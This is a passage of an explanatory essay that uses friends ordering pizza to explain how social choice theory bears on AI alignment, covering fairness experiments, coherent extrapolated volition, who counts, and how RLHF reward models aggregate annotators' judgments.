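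Moore and colleagues ran several comparisons that help with this worry. They found the same trend with amounts drawn at random from 1 to 101. People also preferred the product's choice to the choices made by maximin and by a rule that adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality. For some penalty sizes, this last rule always made the same choice as the product, so the experiment can't show which of the two people prefer. All the participants were adults in the United States dividing benefits among strangers.

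Earlier experiments suggest that people don't fully follow maximin either. Moore and colleagues cite work by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues in which most participants preferred a larger total to the best result for the worst-off. In both literatures, people will give up some of the total to spare somebody a very bad result, but they won't give up everything for a small improvement at the bottom. Average without misery and the Nash product are two ways of making this trade-off. The experiments support the general idea more than they support either formula.

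In practice the formulas often agree. Moore and colleagues applied the sum and the product to three data sets from AI research, including one about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The two rules disagreed in 0.7 to 1.5 percent of cases. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on how one turns the judgments into numbers.

### Judging restaurant choices from outside

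In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) asked 284 people online to judge recommendations for imaginary groups of five. Each participant saw how the members had rated ten restaurants and which one a program recommended. They then rated, on a scale from −3 to 3, whether the choice was fair to everyone, whether the members would be satisfied and whether they would agree on it. Each participant judged only one rule for choosing, applied to four groups. In one group everybody had similar tastes, in another everybody's tastes differed, a third had one outsider, and the fourth had two camps.

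| Rule | Fair | Satisfied | Would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| rule picked by a language model for each group | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| highest sum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| maximin | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| approval | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| highest single rating | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Opinions varied widely around the averages, and the overall differences in fairness between the rules were not statistically significant. The similarity of the members' tastes had a much larger effect, which makes sense because any rule looks fair when everyone likes the same restaurant. In the study's scenario, the group had already visited the top three restaurants on the rule's list, so participants were judging its fourth choice.

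The first row comes from a language model that Waterschoot and colleagues had trained on 288 people's judgments from an earlier study. For each group, the program worked out what each of the six ordinary rules would recommend, used the model to predict how people would judge each result, and chose the result with the best predicted judgment. It used the highest sum for six of the 16 groups and taking turns for four. It chose a different rule for each group with two camps. Its choices looked significantly fairer than the majority rule's overall, and fairer than those of approval and the highest sum when there were two camps. Adapting the rule to the group is sensible, but the program's choices looked only slightly fairer than those from taking turns.

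### How language models judged the same cases

Moore and colleagues also gave their cases to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of charts. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 preferred the product to the sum, as people did. But it did badly on the cases where the two rules agreed, which should have been easier. In the main set, it chose the proposal both rules favored more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. With random amounts, it beat chance under every prompt. Claude 3 gave similar results, and smaller models were closer to guessing.

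*Perceptions of Compromise* (Moore, Levine and Choi, 2024), the one-page summary of this work, reports only that people and capable models both prefer the contractualist rule. The full results are less reassuring, because a model that picks the same compromise as people in the hard cases but misses the easy ones probably isn't reasoning about fairness as people do. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would perform, but they are a reason to test current models on both easy and hard cases.

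Waterschoot and colleagues found that a small Llama model scored the restaurant recommendations higher for fairness than people did, averaging 1.82 compared with 0.55. Its scores also varied much less. Training the model on human judgments brought both the average and the spread closer to people's. In further tests with models of up to 235 billion parameters, those without this training consistently matched people less well than those with it, whatever their size.

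### What talking first does

These experiments on fairness take people's preferences as fixed, but friends usually talk before they order. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested how talking affects preferences. They used deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads briefing papers, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. For each poll, they found the line that fitted the most people's preferences and measured how many people's preferences fitted it.

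After deliberation, more people's preferences were single-peaked along a shared line. The change was larger on issues that had received little public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People didn't generally agree more about what to do, but discussion had brought them closer to agreeing on what the question was. Similarly, friends choosing a pizza might realise that they mainly disagree about how salty it should be, even if they still want different pizzas. The polls combine discussion with reading and expert advice, so the information people received may have contributed as much to the change as the discussion did.

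In 2022 Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that a group with differing opinions could accept. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, they report that people preferred the model's statements to the best opinions written by group members more than 65 percent of the time. When they secretly had the model leave out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to reject the statement. This suggests that the model had been using what people wrote, not just producing pleasant generalities.

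The same line of work at Google DeepMind led to the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The program combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the program uses their criticisms to draft new statements and choose again.

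The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Opinions within the groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers replicated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

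This is the best-supported of the results on helping groups agree, since the experiments had thousands of participants, but the machine's advantage over human mediators was modest, and those mediators were other participants, not professionals. Group members never spoke to one another, so the experiments don't show what the machine would add to an ordinary conversation, or what people would lose by writing to a program instead of talking. The machine also didn't check facts, and a group can agree on something false, as the two duellists did. Finally, the groups had to endorse a written statement, which can acknowledge a minority's objection in an extra sentence, while friends who can order only one pizza have less room to accommodate an objection.

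## Why writers on AI move from toppings to human values, and where the comparison is disputed

Pizza toppings appear in one of the best-known proposals for what a very powerful AI should do. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article on the proposal, asks what people would want if they knew far more and had thought about it for much longer. Nearly all of them might agree that an AI shouldn't turn them into paperclips, the standard example of a machine pursuing a foolish goal, but still disagree about toppings. In that case, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings.

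Other writers on AI use a family at home or a group choosing a restaurant. The argument behind these examples has four steps:

1. An AI system that affects many people has to act on some standard.
2. Those people disagree about what the standard should be.
3. So somebody has to choose how to combine their views, or whose views to follow.
4. Combining views is already difficult when three friends order a pizza.

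If this is right, making AI systems more capable or more obedient won't settle what they should do, because somebody still has to decide whom they obey.

The friends' case is good evidence for the fourth step. On the Tuesday when their majorities formed a cycle, nobody lied, and they all knew the menu and each other's tastes. Yet whatever they ordered, two of the three would have preferred another pizza. This one example is enough to show that goodwill and full information aren't sufficient.

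One example doesn't show how often the problem arises, and cycles are very rare in national elections. The argument also doesn't apply when an AI can treat each person separately, for example by helping Alice and Bob each write a letter the way they like.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks such cases are everywhere. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), he complains that researchers tend to imagine an AI serving either one user or all of humanity. He gives the example of a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot can't please all five all the time.

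A commenter replied that an AI could just make the improvements that almost everyone would welcome, such as saving a person who is dying of cancer. Miller was doubtful, since people can't even agree to spend significant public money on research into longer life. Both have a point, because everyone in the household wants the robot to prevent a fire, but they will still disagree about bedtime.

### Paperclips and toppings

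The proposal in the Arbital article comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him. His extrapolated volition is what he would ask for if he knew better.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone alive. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It then acts where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky counts how strong and settled a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled preference of 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused preference of 60 percent. The AI should also need more agreement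 to steer people towards one particular future than to prevent a specific disaster. Where people's decisions are still unpredictable, it should leave their options open.

Extrapolation could remove some disagreements. If Alice wants mushroom only because she thinks the mushrooms are fresh, she may change her mind when she learns they are tinned. But there is no reason to think better information would make Charlie stop liking pineapple, and Arbital doesn't assume it would.

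Arbital's toppings are an easier case than the friends' pizza, though. An AI can leave toppings alone if people can each order their own. The friends can afford only one pizza, so leaving the matter alone means they go hungry or get whatever they ordered last time. A rule of acting only on agreement favours whoever likes the default, as with the standing order for plain.

When a choice is unavoidable, such as when two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, Arbital recommends a kind they both like. If there isn't one, it recommends a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, with a coin toss if necessary. This advice is sensible, but it is an aggregation rule, as is any decision about how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky called the proposed measures of how unpredictable, confused or remote an extrapolated wish is "ad hoc".

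Arbital also warns against trying to build CEV into the first very powerful AI, because CEV is far too complicated. It presents CEV as something people could agree in advance to attempt later, after a more limited AI has dealt with the immediate dangers.

### Who counts?

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that CEV has the structure of a social choice problem, although writers on it had hardly discussed social choice. The same is true of proposals for an AI to learn its ethics by watching how people behave. Baum argues that the designers of any such system must answer three questions:

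- Standing: whose views does the system include?
- Measurement: how does it find out what those views are?
- Aggregation: how does it combine them?

The AI can't answer these questions itself, because it can't find out what society wants until somebody has specified who belongs to society and how to consult them. Baum compares this to deciding who gets to vote on voting rights. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

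The friends didn't have to decide who had standing, meaning whose preferences should count, because everyone who would eat the pizza was at the table. In Baum's example, a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, who may like to go fast, while everyone else breathes the pollution and has no say. A quarter of all people are under 15, and it seems unfair to ignore them, but nobody would let the toddler in Miller's example make the household's decisions. The question of standing also applies to future people, who may vastly outnumber those alive today. It applies to animals too, since a robot that manages farm animals and learns only from farmers could continue treating the animals cruelly, whereas one that also learned from the animals might set them free. If AI systems had standing, someone could win any vote by making enough copies of them.

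Arbital proposes including every living human, even small children and people who have never heard of AI. Animals get no vote of their own. If people would care about animals after enough reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway, and a minority who cared strongly might be enough to secure that protection.

But this reasoning would also let the AI's builders consult only themselves, since their own extrapolated wishes would include caring about other people if they ought to. Arbital recognises this problem and gives a political answer. People, unlike animals, can get angry and withdraw their support, so "everyone alive" is a natural group for people to agree on.

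A commenter on the page found this unconvincing, arguing that the natural way to avoid conflict would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to obstruct the project. Equal votes would take a great deal of influence away from investors, regulators and researchers, who are best placed to obstruct it. The objection seems logically right to me, so equal votes need a moral defence as well as a political one.

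### Finding out what people want

The friends could ask each other what they prefer, but Bob may say he wants to eat less meat and still order pepperoni every week. Baum gives the similar example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns by watching her will drive fast, while one that learns by asking her how she ought to drive will save energy. One could argue that either method reveals what she really wants.

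The choice of method can greatly affect the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The yearly discount rates ranged from −6 percent, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing.

Even one person's preferences can be circular. Arbital gives the example of somebody who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could give them what they would pick if offered all three at once, or what they would enjoy most, or ask what they would want us to do once they understood the problem. We could also let them choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

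CEV deals with inconsistency by asking what people would want after more thought. Baum doubts that more thought always improves people's values, and cites the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that having children is wrong. If everyone followed that conclusion, humanity would die out. Benatar may be unusual, but designers who choose to idealise people's values still have to decide how long people would think, and whether they would do it alone or together.

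Animals and future people can't answer questions at all, so somebody else has to speak for them. That brings back the question of who.

### Options nobody has imagined

A group ordering pizza can choose from a menu, but it is much less clear what the alternatives are for an AI system. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that they could be all the possible settings of a neural network, which nobody could compare, or just a few answers to one question.

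They illustrate this with a choice of restaurant. Suppose 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors count as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, each floor gets 26 percent of first choices and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent. Hardly anyone would list a restaurant twice, but a chatbot often produces several nearly identical answers, so the comparison with dinner understates the AI problem.

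In the long run, the best options may be ones no living person could describe. Yudkowsky imagines that our extrapolated selves, far more developed than we are now, would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. An AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it might have good reason to stop us destroying the cheesecakes we have. This caution is reasonable, though it assumes we can distinguish pushing people towards an outcome from keeping that outcome available.

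### Values and tastes

If Alice dislikes pepperoni and Bob loves it, neither has made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether killing pigs for food is wrong, each may think the other is mistaken. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values and uncertainties, from social aggregation. Work on AI alignment uses social aggregation to handle differences between people, often without making this explicit.

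Compromise can be a poor solution to a disagreement about what is true. Arbital describes two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. One thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and the other thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither would want an AI to believe a figure halfway between them, but they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from evidence. Arbital expresses the hope that people who disagree about values could accept CEV in the same way. The analogy depends on there being an answer to find, so it offers none to two people who would still disagree after unlimited thought.

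Some people also refuse to trade one value against another. In an example from Baum, one person believes heavy pollution should never be allowed, and another believes nobody should ever be stopped from driving as they like. An AI measuring the strength of these views might find both infinite. The friends could handle Charlie's refusal to eat prawns by ordering something else, but these two people want opposite rules for the same roads.

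Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concludes that we should look for fair principles for AI instead of trying to identify the true morality. Even if somebody discovered the true morality, they probably couldn't convince everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles:

- Look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as basic human rights.
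- Ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most.
- Use social choice theory, either to add up people's views continuously or to let people discuss and vote on principles.

Each has gaps. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that converged on principles such as fairness and privacy, although the people who wrote them disagreed about what the principles meant. Similarly, a group of friends might all agree to order "something nice". Such an agreement is still useful if it rules out some pizzas that somebody would otherwise have ordered.

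### Results that last, and nowhere else to go

A bad pizza spoils one meal, but if an AI helped fix a society's rules for centuries, its mistakes could last as long. In a thought experiment on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build a very powerful AI and tell it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Gabriel similarly warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. A rule for AI therefore needs some way for people to change their minds, whereas the friends can simply order a different pizza next week.

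Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people with very different values might have separate AI systems, just as a divided group of friends can go to two restaurants. This works well for writing assistants but less well for a government that needs one system for all its citizens. Unlike the restaurants, separate AI systems with different goals may also come into conflict with each other.

These differences mostly make the AI problem harder than the pizza problem. They don't weaken the argument that the problem exists, but they make it less likely that the same solutions will work. For example, drawing a ballot from a hat is fine for lunch partly because lunch doesn't matter much and the group can choose again next time.

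### Does combining views just hide a moral choice?

Arbital reports one objection that whoever picks the rule for combining people's views is really deciding what the AI does, so any claim to fairness is empty. Arbital replies that even if no choice is neutral, some are much less selfish than others. We can still prefer a builder who consults everybody to one who makes himself emperor, even though both have made a choice.

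Baum accepts part of the criticism. Some designers may hope that consulting society will save them from thinking about ethics, and Baum argues that it can't, because they must still decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, which are ethical questions. Other designers want people to have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum thinks this is a better reason, but says consulting people at most reduces how much the designers impose their own views. Designers who instead chose an ethical theory directly would face many of the same questions, such as whether future people count.

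In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) raises the more worrying possibility that people could manipulate the result. Designers could count only their allies' values, ask loaded questions or draw convenient boundaries between groups of voters. People outside the project could change the result without touching the AI's code. In the extreme case, if an AI follows the values of everyone currently alive, someone could change its values by killing the people who disagree. To treat this as cheating, the AI would need a standard that doesn't come from the combined values, because the killings would already have changed them.

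I think this objection refutes the claim that a counting rule is neutral, but it doesn't make the rule pointless. May's conditions for majority rule are moral choices too, and friends can accept them before they know which pizza will win. A rule that designers state openly is also easier to criticise than a preference they never mention.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the premise that an AI should satisfy people's preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, may be unable to compare some options, and change what they want over time. Arbital's example of bad help, giving pepperoni pizza to a vegetarian because it would taste best to them, fits this argument well.

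Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that adding up answers can measure the wrong thing. Suppose researchers ask people whether they would enjoy an AI model that reproduces copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be a fair measure of enjoyment, but they are little help in deciding whether the model should do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it might be better to give the copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most people who label harmful text don't notice a particular kind of insult, the majority will approve it, and it may be better to ask the people it insults.

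They think no developer would have an incentive to build a single AI that satisfies humanity's combined preferences. They also think such an AI would face the same problems as central economic planning and would concentrate far too much power. They would rather have many AI systems, each following norms suited to its job. For example, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should help its user without harming others. The people affected should negotiate these norms and be able to accept the reasons for them.

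For the friends, this would mean agreeing that nobody orders anything Charlie is allergic to, and that whoever is paying otherwise chooses. They might well settle on these rules more easily than on a complete ranking of pizzas.

But people can also disagree about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that AI systems could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, and that where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. Where one group's AI seriously harms others, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. This is the least developed part of the proposal, and it covers the cases where the friends' problem is most serious. Their approach is an improvement because it leaves less to decide collectively, but some group still has to make the decisions that remain.

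### An AI that does what a group wants

Thomas Cederborg has a different worry, that combining people's values might work exactly as intended and still be terrible for some of those people. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) considers an extremely powerful AI that always picks the option that would win every two-way vote. Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49 percent suffer. The AI would then make the 49 percent suffer as much as possible. A majority usually has to worry about courts, protests and civil war, so if it barely cares about hurting the minority, it will leave them alone. With an AI that nobody could resist, the majority would no longer have those reasons to hold back.

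Adding up utilities doesn't necessarily help. Cederborg examines a method that rescales everyone's utilities so that they are equally spread out, as measured by variance, and shows that it favours people with extreme tastes. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes. Most people find half of them good and half bad, while one fanatic accepts only one outcome and finds the rest equally worthless. After rescaling, the gap between good and bad is 2 points for an ordinary person but about 1,000 for the fanatic, who can therefore outvote nearly 500 people. With enough possible outcomes, the fanatic could outvote everyone on Earth. Peitler and Schlag's method, which gives everyone the same range of scores, would avoid this particular problem.

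Another approach is to let representatives of each person negotiate, with a random draw if they fail to agree. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for CEV, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cederborg noticed that it rewards people for wanting to hurt others. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the draw picks a single person to decide everything, the others face a 1 percent chance of −100 and at best a 99 percent chance of +1, for an average of −0.01. They would do better to give the 1 percent everything they ask for in exchange for being left unharmed, which is worth 0. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to abandon the random draw as the starting point for negotiations. Nash's bargaining rule had the same weakness in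 the pizza example, where the result depended on what people had waiting at home.

Cederborg doesn't think patches will work. Allowing only changes that make nobody worse off would rule out every option, including doing nothing, because in a group of billions any option is bad for somebody. Dropping the random draw brings back the problem of a cruel majority. According to Cederborg, the underlying fault is that no one has meaningful influence over the AI's goals for them in particular. An earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, describes "a Group" in this sense as an arbitrarily defined abstract entity, and there is no reason to expect that serving it will be good for every individual.

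Arbital has a partial reply to the problem of a selfish majority. Before acting, the AI would use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to determine how they would vote, yes or no, on the result. If they rejected it, the AI would recalculate, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. This might stop the 51 percent, but it makes everybody else's safety depend on the contributors' good nature.

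The group could also leave out preferences about hurting others, or give each person rights that no total can override. Sen's theorem shows that even weak rights can conflict with unanimous preferences, but that conflict seems well worth accepting to prevent torture. Cederborg would say that an AI with these protections for individuals no longer simply does what a group wants. I agree, and I take Cederborg's argument as a strong case for protecting individuals before counting any preferences, at least for an AI too powerful for anyone to resist. The argument is much weaker against combining people's views within such limits, or in systems that people can switch off.

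### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment impossible?

Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all five of his conditions. This does not by itself show that nobody can align an AI with a whole group. Gabriel lists theorems of this kind among the obstacles to combining people's views. According to Conitzer and colleagues, Mishra applied Arrow's theorem in 2023 to the training of AI models on human judgments.

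Arrow's theorem also applies to people choosing a pizza or electing a parliament, so if it made alignment with a group impossible, it would make democracy impossible too. As with voting, the combinations of rankings that cause trouble may never occur. An AI system can also use information that Arrow excluded, such as how strongly people feel and what reasons they give, and it often doesn't need a complete ranking of every outcome. The theorem also has no bearing on the technical problem of getting an AI to follow a standard once people have chosen one.

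Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from the theorem, which is to relax independence. That leaves many possible rules, and as the Math Club found, they can pick different winners from the same ballots. Designers still have to choose a rule and defend it.

Relaxing independence also gives some power to whoever writes the menu. The friends' menu comes from the pizzeria, which has no interest in whether they choose ham or pineapple. When people compare a chatbot's answers, those answers usually come from the model itself, so its developers influence both the options and the rule for choosing between them.

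## How AI training already combines people's judgments

Developers use a rule for combining views whenever they train a chatbot on the judgments of people who disagree, even if nobody involved thinks of it as a vote. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it works:

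1. A language model writes answers to a prompt. People called annotators look at two answers at a time and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
3. They train the language model to give answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

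The reward model usually relies on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If *r* is an answer's score, the probability that an annotator prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is

*P*(*y* beats *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88 percent of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

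Each answer gets only one score, as though all the annotators shared the same taste and disagreed only by mistake. That is reasonable if they are judging a fact, such as whether the pizzeria is open. But if they disagree about whether pineapple tastes good, a single score for pineapple has to combine their different tastes.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

If annotators have compared every pair of answers to a prompt many times, and the reward model can give each answer any score, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does. An answer's Borda score *B*(*y*) is its chance of beating an answer drawn at random from those being compared, where drawing the answer itself counts as half a win.

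The proof is short. At the best fit, a tiny change to *r*(*y*) can't make the recorded choices more probable. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this happens only when each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

*B*(*y*) = the average, over all answers *z*, of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

Let *f*(*t*) be the average of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all *z*. This function is the same for every answer, and it always increases with *t*. Since *B*(*y*) = *f*(*r*(*y*)), the answer with the higher Borda score also has the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace parts of this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

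We can fit the same formula to the Math Club's 55 ballots. Only the differences between rewards matter, so cheese can start at 0:

| | Comparisons won | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 61.8% | 0.98 |
| Ham | 60.9% | 0.95 |
| Pepperoni | 48.6% | 0.54 |
| Mushroom | 45.9% | 0.45 |
| Cheese | 32.7% | 0 |

Pineapple gets the top reward, just as it won the Borda count. But no set of five scores can reproduce the results of all ten contests. These rewards predict that pineapple beats ham 51 percent of the time, although ham wins that contest 28 to 27, and that pepperoni beats mushroom 52 percent of the time, when the real figure is 71 percent.

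The last step of training can turn a tiny lead into a large one. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(*kr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *k* measures how hard the developers push towards high rewards. Suppose a model originally recommends the five toppings equally often. After training with *k* = 1, it recommends pineapple 28 percent of the time and ham 27 percent. With *k* = 100, it recommends pineapple 96 percent of the time, although the club was almost evenly split.

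Developers can also change the winner unintentionally when they clean their data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several judgments on each pair, keep only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Training then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Ham wins four contests and pineapple three, so ham gets the top reward.

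Neither result describes real training exactly, because annotators compare only a small sample of answers and the reward model has to estimate scores for the rest. But the Borda result does identify the goal that training approximates, which is an answer with broad appeal. Critics of Borda complain that it favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate. A developer might want that in a chatbot that gives medical advice, but not in one that writes poems.

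### Mushrooms listed twice

Rewards that follow the Borda count also depend on which options are on the menu. Suppose the pizzeria lists fresh and tinned mushrooms separately, and all 55 students rank the two next to each other. Ham gains 33 points from the extra option and pineapple gains only 29, so ham now wins 167 to 165.

A chatbot's many near-identical answers can have the same effect. Their number depends on how developers sampled the answers, and it shouldn't affect which of the other answers is best. Standard training fails a test for this, which Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed and Halpern and colleagues describe. If we add a close copy of an answer, the copy should get nearly the same reward as the original, and the other answers' rewards should barely change.

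Procaccia and colleagues also found a remedy, which gives less weight to answers that are similar to others. If fresh and tinned mushrooms count for half each, ham and pineapple go back to 134 and 136 points, and pineapple wins again. Their proof assumes that people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers. Developers also have to decide how to measure similarity, since a program may score two answers as almost identical when the word "not" gives them opposite meanings.

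### Reversing a unanimous preference

If training can give each answer any score, it never reverses a preference that all the annotators share. Real reward models are more constrained because they calculate each score from a list of numbers, called features, that describe the answer. This lets them score new answers, but it also means that changing one answer's score changes others.

The simplest reward model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can rank two answers the wrong way round even when everyone agrees which is better and the developers know everyone's complete ranking. The proof covers Bradley–Terry training and most similar methods.

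This pizza example has the same structure as one in Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Each pizza has two features, cheese and crispness, measured relative to a plain pizza. Alice and Bob care only about cheese, and Charlie cares only about crispness. All three compare every pair of pizzas, and we fit one weight for each feature to their choices.

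| | Cheese | Crispness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, improved recipe | 1 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Deep-pan | 2 | −10 | 0.40 |
| Stuffed crust | 30 | −12 | 0.86 |

All three friends prefer the improved recipe to the old one, but it gets a lower reward. The best-fitting weights are about 0.014 for each point of cheese and −0.038 for each point of crispness. On the other five pairs, Alice and Bob outvote Charlie and always choose the less crisp pizza, so crispness gets a negative weight. This puts the two plain pizzas in the wrong order, but they are so similar that the mistake hardly affects how well the rewards predict the friends' choices overall.

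A more flexible reward model would fix this example, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that there is always a larger example with the same problem. If the score is a polynomial of degree *d* in the features, *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 answers are enough to cause it. A linear model, like the one here, needs four answers, and a polynomial of degree ten needs 112. They also prove a similar result for simple neural networks of any fixed width.

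Hollender and Kraiczy are more worried about this failure when training is based on a few written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, than when it uses thousands of annotators, who will hardly ever all agree. If each principle acts as a voter, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could still get the higher reward. It also seems a bad sign if a method can ignore unanimous agreement, since every standard voting rule respects it.

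Ge and colleagues propose a replacement that never reverses a unanimous preference. It considers the answers that a linear model can rank first without overruling everybody, and picks the one with the most majority wins. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) comes closer to a practical method. Its algorithm violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than ordinary linear training on both artificial and real data. Hollender and Kraiczy propose keeping the usual training and changing the comparisons. They show that linear models preserve unanimous preferences if, among other assumptions, the compared answers differ by equal amounts and equally often in every direction. Real data won't fit this pattern,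 but developers have some control over which answers they ask people to compare.

### How much can comparisons miss?

Comparisons don't directly record how strongly people feel, but they can provide some evidence of it if people sometimes choose at random between options they like almost equally. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the person prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(β(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))). The number β measures how decisive people are. When it is very large, people nearly always pick the option they like better, however small the difference, so their choices no longer provide evidence of how strongly they feel.

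They then ask how much average utility a training method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method loses nothing, and a distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of what was possible.

A pizza version of their main example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 10. Suppose 4.8 percent of people give anchovy pizza a utility of 1 and every other pizza 0. Everyone else gives anchovy 0 and every other pizza 0.01. The anchovy lovers almost always choose anchovy. The rest hardly care, so they still choose it 47.5 percent of the time. Overall, anchovy wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other pizza. Yet anchovy's average utility is about 0.048, five times that of the others. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses,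 and with a long menu no method can do much better than guess which pizza has the highest average utility.

Gölz and colleagues show that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The table gives their bounds for large β. Nash learning is an alternative to RLHF that doesn't use a reward model.

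| | Free to change the model completely | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most about β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |

RLHF can do badly in the last column because of which answers people compared. Suppose the annotators mostly compared pizzas A and B with a popular pizza C, but the pizzeria has almost stopped making C. Most people mildly like A and don't like B at all, while a tiny minority loves B. Because of that minority, B may beat C slightly more often than A does. B then gets a higher reward than A, although A has a far higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can do this badly when people compare the same mix of answers that the original model produces.

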